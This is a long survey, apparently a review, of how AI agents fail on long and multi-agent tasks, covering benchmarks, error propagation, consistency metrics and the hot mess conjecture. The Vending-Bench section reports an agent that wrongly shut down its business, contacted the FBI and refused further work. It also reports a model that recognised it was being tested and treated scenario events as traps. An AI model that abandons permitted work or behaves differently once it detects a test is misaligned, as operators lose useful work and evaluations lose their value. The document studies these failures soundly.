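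Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the belief that had caused the loop.

These figures come only from failed runs, which limits what we can conclude from them about agents in general. If an agent uses the evidence and corrects its belief, the run will often succeed and be left out of the sample. We would therefore expect unused evidence and failed repairs to be common here even if agents usually used the evidence and repaired their mistakes.

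Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring an agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have prevented the failure in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after the restart. They based these judgements on the records, and nobody reran the agents. The runs also provide little evidence about damage to the outside world, because in 92 of them no action affected a shared or third-party system.

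A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking its labels against those of people working from the same instructions. In the 88 runs where they could compare the step where Claude placed the origin of the fault with the step human annotators had earlier marked as decisive, the two coincided in 45% and were within one step of each other in 59%. Some difference is expected because the decisive step can come after the original fault. Separate results from Rahman and colleagues also give reason for caution. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found the exact step in 27% of the failed coding runs and 32% of the terminal runs.

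A search of the original records, which needed no annotation, showed that 26 of one system's 58 runs crashed because a model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. Yet the human annotators blamed most of these failures on an agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

### Where agents break as tasks get longer

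Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks longer and recorded when success fell, whereas the studies above compare steps within a run. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It lengthens a task either by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check before a file is changed, or by joining several tasks into one. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs from models in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families.

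In most domains, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply after a few more subtasks. The length at which it dropped varied widely. Web agents failed after very few added subtasks, while agents working with operating systems and databases lasted longer. Robot tasks became much harder with even a small increase in length.

A plateau followed by a sharp drop conflicts with the baseline p^N, which assumes that every subtask carries the same risk. Under that assumption, the first added subtasks would lower the success rate by the most percentage points. The risk may rise as the agent works, or the added subtasks may be harder than the original ones. Joining tasks also creates extra work in keeping track of them. As with METR's data, we can't tell from final outcomes alone which explanation is right.

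Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Bad planning of subtasks, limited memory and forgetting earlier instructions accounted for a large share. In one of their examples, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payment records. Much later, the agent proposes a clean-up that would alter them, although the instruction is still in its context.

A language model assigned the causes. It agreed closely with one human expert on 40 failed runs (kappa 0.84), but two human experts agreed less closely with each other (0.61). The model may therefore have been better at matching one expert's classifications than at identifying why the runs failed. The categories also overlap, since an agent that forgets an instruction will often make a bad plan as a result.

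### A year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench*, a simulation of a small business, shows how an agent can go wrong slowly. In the original version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and tells a second agent when to refill the machine. No single task is difficult, but a run can last 2,000 messages.

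The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The usual cause was a small misunderstanding about deliveries. A supplier would confirm a delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent would assume the goods had arrived. The second agent then reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often looked for another explanation.

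In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee still left its account the next day, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, then refused to do any more work. It still had most of its money, and only its mistaken belief about the business kept it from selling snacks.

An agent could recover even long after a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email and inferred from its date that the goods might have arrived after its last attempt to refill the machine. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

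Backlund and Petersson argue that the breakdowns weren't simply due to the context getting longer. The harness kept only the latest 30,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically stopped selling 51 days after reaching that limit, when its context was no longer growing. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. With so few models, this is weak evidence, and it doesn't rule out forgetting, because a full memory loses its oldest contents every day.

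Current models do far better. The second version of the test lasts a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance, so its results aren't directly comparable with the first. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, with margins of about $1,100 and $2,100. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. These averages are far above the starting balance of $500, but a high average can still include a bad run.

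The newest result shows a different kind of persistent belief. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was right that it was being tested, and the test's description does mention dishonest suppliers and refund requests. But it still had to run the business well to score well. It bargained weakly, and it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices and kept its profits down over the year.

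## How do errors spread between agents that work together?

Developers often divide a large job among several agents, each with its own instructions and context. This can keep a mistake from spreading, because an agent that never receives a wrong statement can't build on it. But the agents have to exchange results, and any errors in those results pass from one agent to another.

Suppose a team of agents is writing a report on a company, and the agent that looks up the revenue misreads £4 million as £40 million. It passes the figure to the agent writing the text, and that agent has no reason to doubt it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure. It lists handovers in ordinary prose as a risk factor because prose offers more ways to express a wrong result that looks valid.

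Shared memory can spread the figure further. If the first agent saves it in a notes file that the whole team uses, every agent that opens the file will receive it, including any that join later.

Many teams have a coordinator, an agent that plans the work and gives the others their tasks. If the coordinator asks for a report on the wrong company, the report will be useless even if every worker does its part perfectly. In 20% of the failed runs of CaptainAgent, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues annotated, the coordinator had given the group a wrong task.

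Agents may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared.

### A taxonomy of team failures

The best-known classification of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which appeared in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

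- faults in the design of the system, such as an agent that disobeys the task specification or repeats steps
- misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring a colleague's input
- missing or inadequate checks of the result

According to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), the taxonomy is based on 150 runs annotated by experts, in which the most common failures were misalignment between agents and missing verification. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 runs agreed with a kappa of 0.88, which is high for this kind of work.

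The MAST categories describe how a run went wrong but don't measure how far an error spread. They also reflect the systems of the time, in which agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context, and found that some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't occur there. Such teams have other problems, such as an agent never discovering what another agent can do.

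### Relays and votes

The harm an error does depends on how the team combines its members' work. In a relay, each agent continues from the previous agent's result. If five agents are each 95% reliable and nobody repairs a mistake, the relay succeeds 0.95^5, or 77%, of the time. This is the baseline p^N, with N counting agents instead of steps.

In a vote, several agents do the same task and the majority answer wins. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

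| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relay of five agents, each 95% reliable | 77% | 95% |
| Vote of three agents, each 80% reliable | 89.6% | 80% |

When agents tend to fail together, the relay succeeds more often, just as a single agent does on a long task when its errors cluster. The vote fails more often, because most of the agents are more likely to be wrong at once. It can even do worse than a single agent. If exactly two of the three agents were wrong whenever any of them was, the majority would be wrong on 30% of questions, although each agent was wrong on only 20%.

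In most teams, agents generally do different parts of a job and pass their work along. As *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out, agents that work on different subtasks provide no redundancy, so the whole job succeeds only if every part is right. To benefit from voting, a system must have several agents repeat the same work, as some systems do for every very small step.

### Planting an error in one agent

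The relay calculation assumes that no agent corrects an earlier agent's error. Researchers test this assumption by planting a known error and tracking it through the team.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents then relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. In chains of agents, the error spread one agent at a time, but in teams with a coordinator it spread to all the workers at once after the coordinator adopted it.

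How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator spread to the whole team. When the error started with a worker, the infection rate was only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. In each round, every colleague who holds the error has a chance β of passing it on, so an agent that hears from k such colleagues adopts it with probability

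1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where every agent talks to every other, the fitted β was 0.37, so one infected colleague convinces an agent 37% of the time and three convince it 75% of the time. An agent that holds the error has a chance δ of dropping it in each round. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never did.

In the model, an error grows at first if β × ρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the network) reflects how densely the agents are connected. If five agents all hear from each other, ρ is 4 and β × ρ is 1.48, far above the threshold. The test is less useful for a chain. If the chain is strictly one-way, ρ is zero and the test predicts no growth, even though the error can still reach the last agent.

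These infection rates are probably near the worst case. The error was part of an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. The rates also include agents that relied on the error, whether or not the task failed.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on final answers and found much less damage from a single source. They tested six kinds of agent teams on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error planted in one agent's input lowered accuracy by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 27 points when the error was in the input that all the agents shared. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

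An error in the shared input doesn't have to spread, because every agent has it from the start. The large loss in that case shows the danger of a faulty shared memory, where no agent has a correct copy to compare with. An error that only one agent receives often does little harm to the team's answers, as the small loss shows, at least on questions where the other agents still have the correct evidence.

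Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how errors spread. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the team's connections to rank different set-ups by sensitivity. The predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the connections. The method was less reliable at predicting the size of the effect than at ranking the set-ups.

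### Carrying an error without enlarging it

An error can pass from agent to agent without causing others. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), agents passed a set of twelve facts along a chain, and the researchers changed one of them, an owner's name. The wrong name survived three more handovers in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format of the messages. The agents passed on the other eleven facts at least as accurately as in chains without the planted error.

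No agent could have corrected the name, because none of the other facts implied what it should be. The experiment therefore tests whether a wrong fact leads to errors in the facts around it, but not whether agents correct errors when they can.

Bu, Peng and colleagues tested that in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026). They split 120 arithmetic word problems into four stages (extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it) and gave each stage to a separate agent. Every agent after the first normally saw only the previous agent's message. They planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage, then varied how many of the later agents could also see the original problem. The table gives the share of problems solved.

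| Model | One agent, one call | Team, no planted error | Planted error, problem hidden | Planted error, problem visible to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 57% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 69% | 20% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | 78% | 83% | 19% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 20% | 13% | 37% |

Showing agents the problem restored much of the lost accuracy, and most of the gain came from showing it to the agent that came right after the mistake. The longer prompt can't explain this, because Qwen3-14B kept 69% of its error-free accuracy when it could read the problem but only 22% when Bu and colleagues replaced every word of it with a blank. Passing on the full message history was a poor substitute because it also contained the error.

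The later agents didn't always ignore the wrong message, even when they could see the problem themselves. Phi-4 and Llama were 21 and 13 points more accurate, respectively, when the researchers replaced the wrong message with a line containing no information.

The second column of figures suggests that the team's design can itself hurt performance. On three of the four models, the four-stage team did worse than a single call to the same model, even without a planted error. A three-stage version did about as well as the single call. All four models are small and ran without extended reasoning, so the losses may differ in size for stronger agents.

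### When a message overrides correct evidence

According to decision theory, someone who is free to ignore a message can't be worse off, on average, for having received it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models.

One model wrote a draft answer, and a second model received the draft along with evidence of its own, such as retrieved documents or the structure of a database. The researchers tested five receiving models on five benchmarks and compared their answers with and without the draft. They counted a question as solvable if the receiving model answered it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three attempts.

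The draft turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 297 of 2,667 solvable questions, or 11.1%. The highest rate for any combination of model and benchmark was 32%. In 77 of 82 such cases that were audited, the receiver had copied the draft's wrong answer. When Gong and colleagues reversed a draft's conclusion but kept most of the rest, the receivers' accuracy changed in line with the new conclusion.

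The experiment suggests that this happens because models give too much weight to a stated answer, whoever it comes from, and not because of social pressure. Relabelling the draft as "unverified tool output", or removing the label, made no clear difference to how often the draft overrode a correct answer. Telling the receiver to give priority to its own evidence made no clear difference either, and letting it answer before it saw the draft didn't protect it.

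Messages also helped. On questions where the draft was right, removing it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points on the three benchmarks tested. A team therefore needs to know which messages to distrust, rather than have its members ignore each other. Gong and colleagues calculate that a detector of wrong drafts must be right about 66% of the time on one benchmark, and 94% on another, before removing the drafts it flags does more good than harm.

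Chains of agents can also reduce errors overall, when later agents remove more errors than they add. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) scored the unsupported or false claims in each agent's output. The score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third.

Hallucination scores can be wrong for teams of agents because agents discuss each other's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which three agents planned a trip, some of them with wrong information. A language model compared the agents' statements with the facts and counted an agent as hallucinating when it was only reporting a teammate's error. This makes an error appear to have spread to an agent that had actually caught it.

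### Does a team make more errors than one agent?

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- independent: the agents work separately, and a final step combines their results
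- decentralised: the agents debate with each other in rounds
- centralised: a coordinator distributes the work and checks the results
- hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly

Kim and colleagues define error amplification as a team's error rate divided by that of a single agent, so a factor of 2 means twice the error rate. Their published factors, which they derive from the text of the recorded runs, are much larger.

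| Structure | Tasks completed | Published error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the completion rates and shows that the published factors can't be ratios of failed tasks. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. Independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often.

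The factor of 17.2 isn't evidence of spreading either, because independent agents never exchange messages that could carry an error from one to another. Kim and colleagues attribute the figure to agents duplicating errors that nobody corrects. In their statistical model of what determines success, the amplification factor had no significant effect once they accounted for the other features of a team.

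The study's measurements of factual errors support a more modest conclusion. Teams whose members checked each other, through a coordinator or a debate, made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. Teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more.

Whether a team completed more tasks depended mainly on the kind of work.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
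| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

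Every kind of team did worse than one agent at crafting and software repair. The centralised team completed 27.8% of the terminal tasks in a sixth benchmark, compared with 34.4% for one agent. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, since one agent can study a company's costs while another studies its revenue. But in crafting, each action changes the materials available for the next, so an agent that doesn't know exactly what the others have done will plan for the wrong situation.

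Part of the loss comes from giving every team the same total token budget as the single agent. Each member had fewer tokens for reasoning, and messages between members used up some of those. The equal budgets make the comparison fair on token use, but a team with a larger budget might not lose as much. The results for software repair and terminal tasks come from only 20 tasks each, and the margin of error for a single combination of model and team is around 20 points, so small differences there mean little.

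### Do different models make the same mistakes?

How much a second agent helps depends on whether it errs on the same questions as the first. Suppose an agent gets 20% of questions wrong, and a checker corrects a wrong answer whenever it can solve the question itself, which it can 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, only 4% of answers stay wrong, but if they share every error, the checker corrects nothing and 20% stay wrong.

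*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes this worse. Question difficulty could explain some of the similarity, because better models fail mostly on the same hard questions. It also matters whether two models give the same wrong answer, because a checker that gets a different answer at least has a reason to look again.

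*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots and so correct each other less well. But mixing models hasn't brought a clear benefit in experiments. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. These results don't isolate the effect of model diversity, since most of the mixed teams replaced a strong model with a weaker one.

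Gong and colleagues removed the draft on questions where it was wrong and had a different model answer in place of the original receiver. Changing the model raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points beyond the gain from removing the draft, and a model from the same family helped about as much as one from another family. This suggests that models with a common origin can still make different mistakes, at least on these benchmarks.

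A checker needs access to the evidence, even if it makes different mistakes from the agents it checks. Bu and colleagues added an inspector to their team of four and compared versions with and without access to the original problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector had access. On both Qwen models, the inspector without access didn't change the outcome of any question.

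## How differently does an agent act when a task is repeated?

A second agent is a poor checker if it fails on the same tasks as the first. Retrying is similarly wasteful when one agent fails the same tasks every time, though its users can learn which tasks to avoid. If its failures vary between attempts, retrying may help, but one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. The simplest measures of inconsistency therefore compare either the results or the actions across several runs of the same task.

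### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two scores summarise the results of k runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can show which attempt works. tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer normally gets only one attempt.

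Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their runs.

| | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

To estimate pass^k, researchers score each task separately and then average. *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual formula. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, its score is

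C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If three of four runs succeeded, for example, there are six pairs of runs, and both runs succeeded in three of them, so pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, which is too high because it allows a run to be paired with itself.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The agent passed the formal checks on all five runs in 15 scenarios, on some runs in 16, and on none in one. The scores in this table are calculated from those counts.

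| Number of runs, k | pass@k | pass^k | pass^k if all scenarios were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 59.7% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 53.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% | 20.0% |

pass^k falls more slowly than in the last column because some scenarios are much easier for this agent than others, the same hidden difficulty that pairs of runs reveal in studies of hazards.

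*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-run success rate. The ratio is the chance that an agent that succeeds at a task once will also succeed on the next k − 1 runs. For the GLM-5.1 agent, it is 65% with k = 5.

### How unstable current agents are

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and repeated each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B was far less predictable. It succeeded in 51.7% of its runs and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer,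 whose replies could also differ between runs.

Results vary even on tasks with no customer. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 85 hard tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific software. Among the models with at least three valid attempts at every task, 28.0% of model–task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three. OpenAI's Astra had such mixed results on 8 tasks, a Kimi model on 29 and a Gemini model on 33.

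The share of tasks with mixed results rises with the number of runs, so the 28.0% over three runs isn't comparable with the 16 in 32 that Podivilov and colleagues found over five. It is fairer to compare how often two runs of the same task have different results. When three runs are mixed, two of the three possible pairs differ, so the rate in ScienceIDE is two thirds of 28.0%, or 18.7%. For the GLM-5.1 agent it is 25.6%.

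An average score can hide these differences. The GLM-5.1 agent's overall quality score, which combines the formal checks with ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 over the five runs. Scenarios that newly passed offset those that newly failed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same effect when it repeated tasks from an existing benchmark. New runs tended to score lower on tasks the original run had passed and higher on tasks it had failed, but the average over all tasks moved by 0.03 at most. Of the 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, only 12 were passed every time.

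Stable results can still be wrong. Astra succeeded in 63.1% of its ScienceIDE runs and had few tasks with mixed results, so most of its failures came on tasks that it failed every time. Some of these failures were nearly identical. In all three attempts at one task from an astrophysics program, Astra changed a natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm in a routine that wasn't the faulty one. Across three such tasks, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made this edit in nine failed attempts. A user who ran the agent again to check its answer would have got the same wrong repair.

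### Comparing the actions

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Suppose an agent fixes a bug three times:

- Run A searches the code, reads the manual, edits a file, runs the tests and submits.
- Run B reads the manual first and then searches the code, but otherwise does the same.
- Run C is like run A but skips the tests.

One way to compare two runs of the same task is overlap, the number of distinct tools that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either. Another is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one run's sequence into the other's. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

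| Compared with run A | Overlap of tools | Edit distance | Similarity of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run B | 5/5 = 1.00 | 2 | 1 − 2/5 = 0.60 |
| Run C | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 |

By edit distance, run C is closer to run A than run B is, even though run C skipped the tests and run B only swapped two harmless steps. Runs can therefore differ in their actions without any of them being wrong. For this reason, Li and colleagues check only the final state of the records and, in some tasks, the agent's last message. They accept any sequence of actions that produces the correct result without side effects.

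In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 short tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same request. The sequences of tools that agents called had an average similarity of 0.87 across runs, while the details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, had an average overlap of 0.69. Differences in these details had no clear link to failure, but differences in the sequences did. In the half of the model–task combinations with more consistent sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half.

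Yagubyan proposes sequence similarity as a sign of reliability that needs no answer key. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses similar scores to estimate how much to trust a particular run. But the comparison is between different tasks, and a hard or vague task may cause both varied sequences and failures, so making an agent follow the same sequence every time wouldn't necessarily make it right more often.

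Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those two steps. We can infer little about long tasks from this, because even the hard tasks in the study took three tool calls on average.

### Do runs fail because they leave the usual path?

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared an agent's successes with its own failures on the same task, which avoided the problem of comparing different tasks. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as Gmail and Notion. The models succeeded every time on 12.5% of the model–task pairs and failed every time on 65.0%. The other 22.5%, or 515 pairs, had mixed results.

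Lee's "canonical solution path" is the unordered set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs of a task. When scoring a model, Lee leaves out all runs by models from the same family, so that the model's own successes don't help define the set it is judged against. Each run's score is the overlap between its tools and this set.

In the mixed pairs that Lee could analyse, overlap was on average 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference is statistically clear but modest, and in 40% of pairs the successful runs were no closer to the usual path than the failed ones. The difference was not clear in the first half of the runs, but it appeared by the three-quarter mark and was largest at the end. Within a run, a call to a tool outside the usual set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it.

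Lee concludes that drifting from the usual path causes failure. Each comparison uses the same model and task, so neither ability nor difficulty can explain why one run failed, and Lee attributes the difference to random sampling. But this shows only that chance decides which runs fail, and chance could act through something other than the choice of tools. An agent that misreads a figure early may run into errors later and try unusual tools to get around them. The drift would then be a result of a failure already under way. The usual set also often includes the tools that finish the job, so a run that breaks down before the end will match that set less closely, whatever went wrong.

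In one of Lee's examples, the usual tools for the task fetched data, wrote a file and declared the work done. GLM-4.6 succeeded in one run after six steps. In a failed run, it made the same first five choices, then tried to fetch a web page in a different format and made another 32 unusual calls without writing the file. We can't tell from the tool names alone whether the sixth call caused the failure or the agent was already missing something it needed.

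Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the drift and the failure. Lee hasn't done the direct test, which would be to copy runs partway through, steer some of the copies back towards the usual tools, and compare the results. The paper also estimates, by calculation, not experiment, that restarting the runs with the lowest overlap would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate assumes that restarted runs would match the overlap of successful ones, and it covers only tasks already known to have mixed results.

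### Consistency as part of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include consistency in a broader set of measures, alongside robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the harm its failures do. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, on GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks in tau-bench that had no known grading errors. Their four measures of consistency cover

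- outcomes: whether the runs of a task all succeed or all fail
- the mix of actions: how often each type of action occurs
- the order of actions, scored by edit distance as above
- resources: how much the cost, time and number of calls vary

If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if half of them succeed. With few runs, the score tends to be too high. An agent whose success is a coin toss should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

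Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall reliability score that combines consistency, robustness and prediction of failures improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These trends are hard to interpret because outcome consistency depends on accuracy. An agent that solves each task 10% of the time scores 0.64. If its success rate rises to 50%, its score drops to 0, and the score returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. A model can therefore become less consistent just because it has begun to solve tasks it used to fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. They argue that consistency is still worth measuring separately, because two agents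 with equal accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable. The pass^k metric doesn't have this problem, because an agent can't raise it by failing every time.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that the mix of actions was much more consistent than their order. They call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a limitation in how agents plan. However, the mix can never score lower than the order on these measures, because any difference in the mix also adds to the edit distance used to score order, while a change of order doesn't affect the mix score. The mix score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and it falls very little when the differences are small. Suppose one run makes three searches and then reads two files, while another makes two searches and then reads three. Both search first and read afterwards,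 but they score 0.97 for the mix and 0.80 for the order. A gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that agents choose the right actions and put them in an unstable order.

Even when every run succeeds, varied routes make an agent's work harder to audit and its bills harder to predict. But an agent that tries several approaches may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave the two measures of actions out of the overall score.

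## How much of an agent's error is inconsistent?

Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. Hägele and colleagues look only at errors and ask how much of an agent's error is the same in every run and how much changes between runs. They test a conjecture that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published three years earlier.

### The hot mess conjecture

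According to a well-known argument about the dangers of AI, a system far more intelligent than people could cause a disaster by pursuing a slightly wrong goal very effectively. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this assumes a very intelligent system will also be very coherent, with one fixed goal behind everything it does. People fit this assumption poorly, since they are the most intelligent animals but often pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein therefore conjectured that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence.

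The first test was a survey of 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them chose 60 entities in total, covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including the one who had chosen the organisms, then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them the hypothesis. The coherence question had three phrasings: how well a single fixed goal explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess".

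Living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models that ranked higher for intelligence all tended to rank lower for coherence. The models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. Intelligent creatures may also be harder to understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain fewer of its actions.

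Even if the conjecture is true, a less coherent system may be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves the goal. If capability triples while that fraction halves, effectiveness rises by half.

A footnote restates the conjecture in terms of bias and variance. In this version, when a very intelligent system does something that nobody intended, the error should come mostly from variance in its behaviour and only rarely from a bias towards some other goal. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure this.

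### Calculating error-incoherence

Statisticians usually estimate a model's variance by training it several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model repeatedly on the same question. In their main multiple-choice tests, each question had 30 runs, three for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and random sampling.

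For each question, they divide the average error into squared bias and variance. They then add up the results for all the questions and calculate

error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

The index is 0 if a model makes exactly the same errors in every run, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

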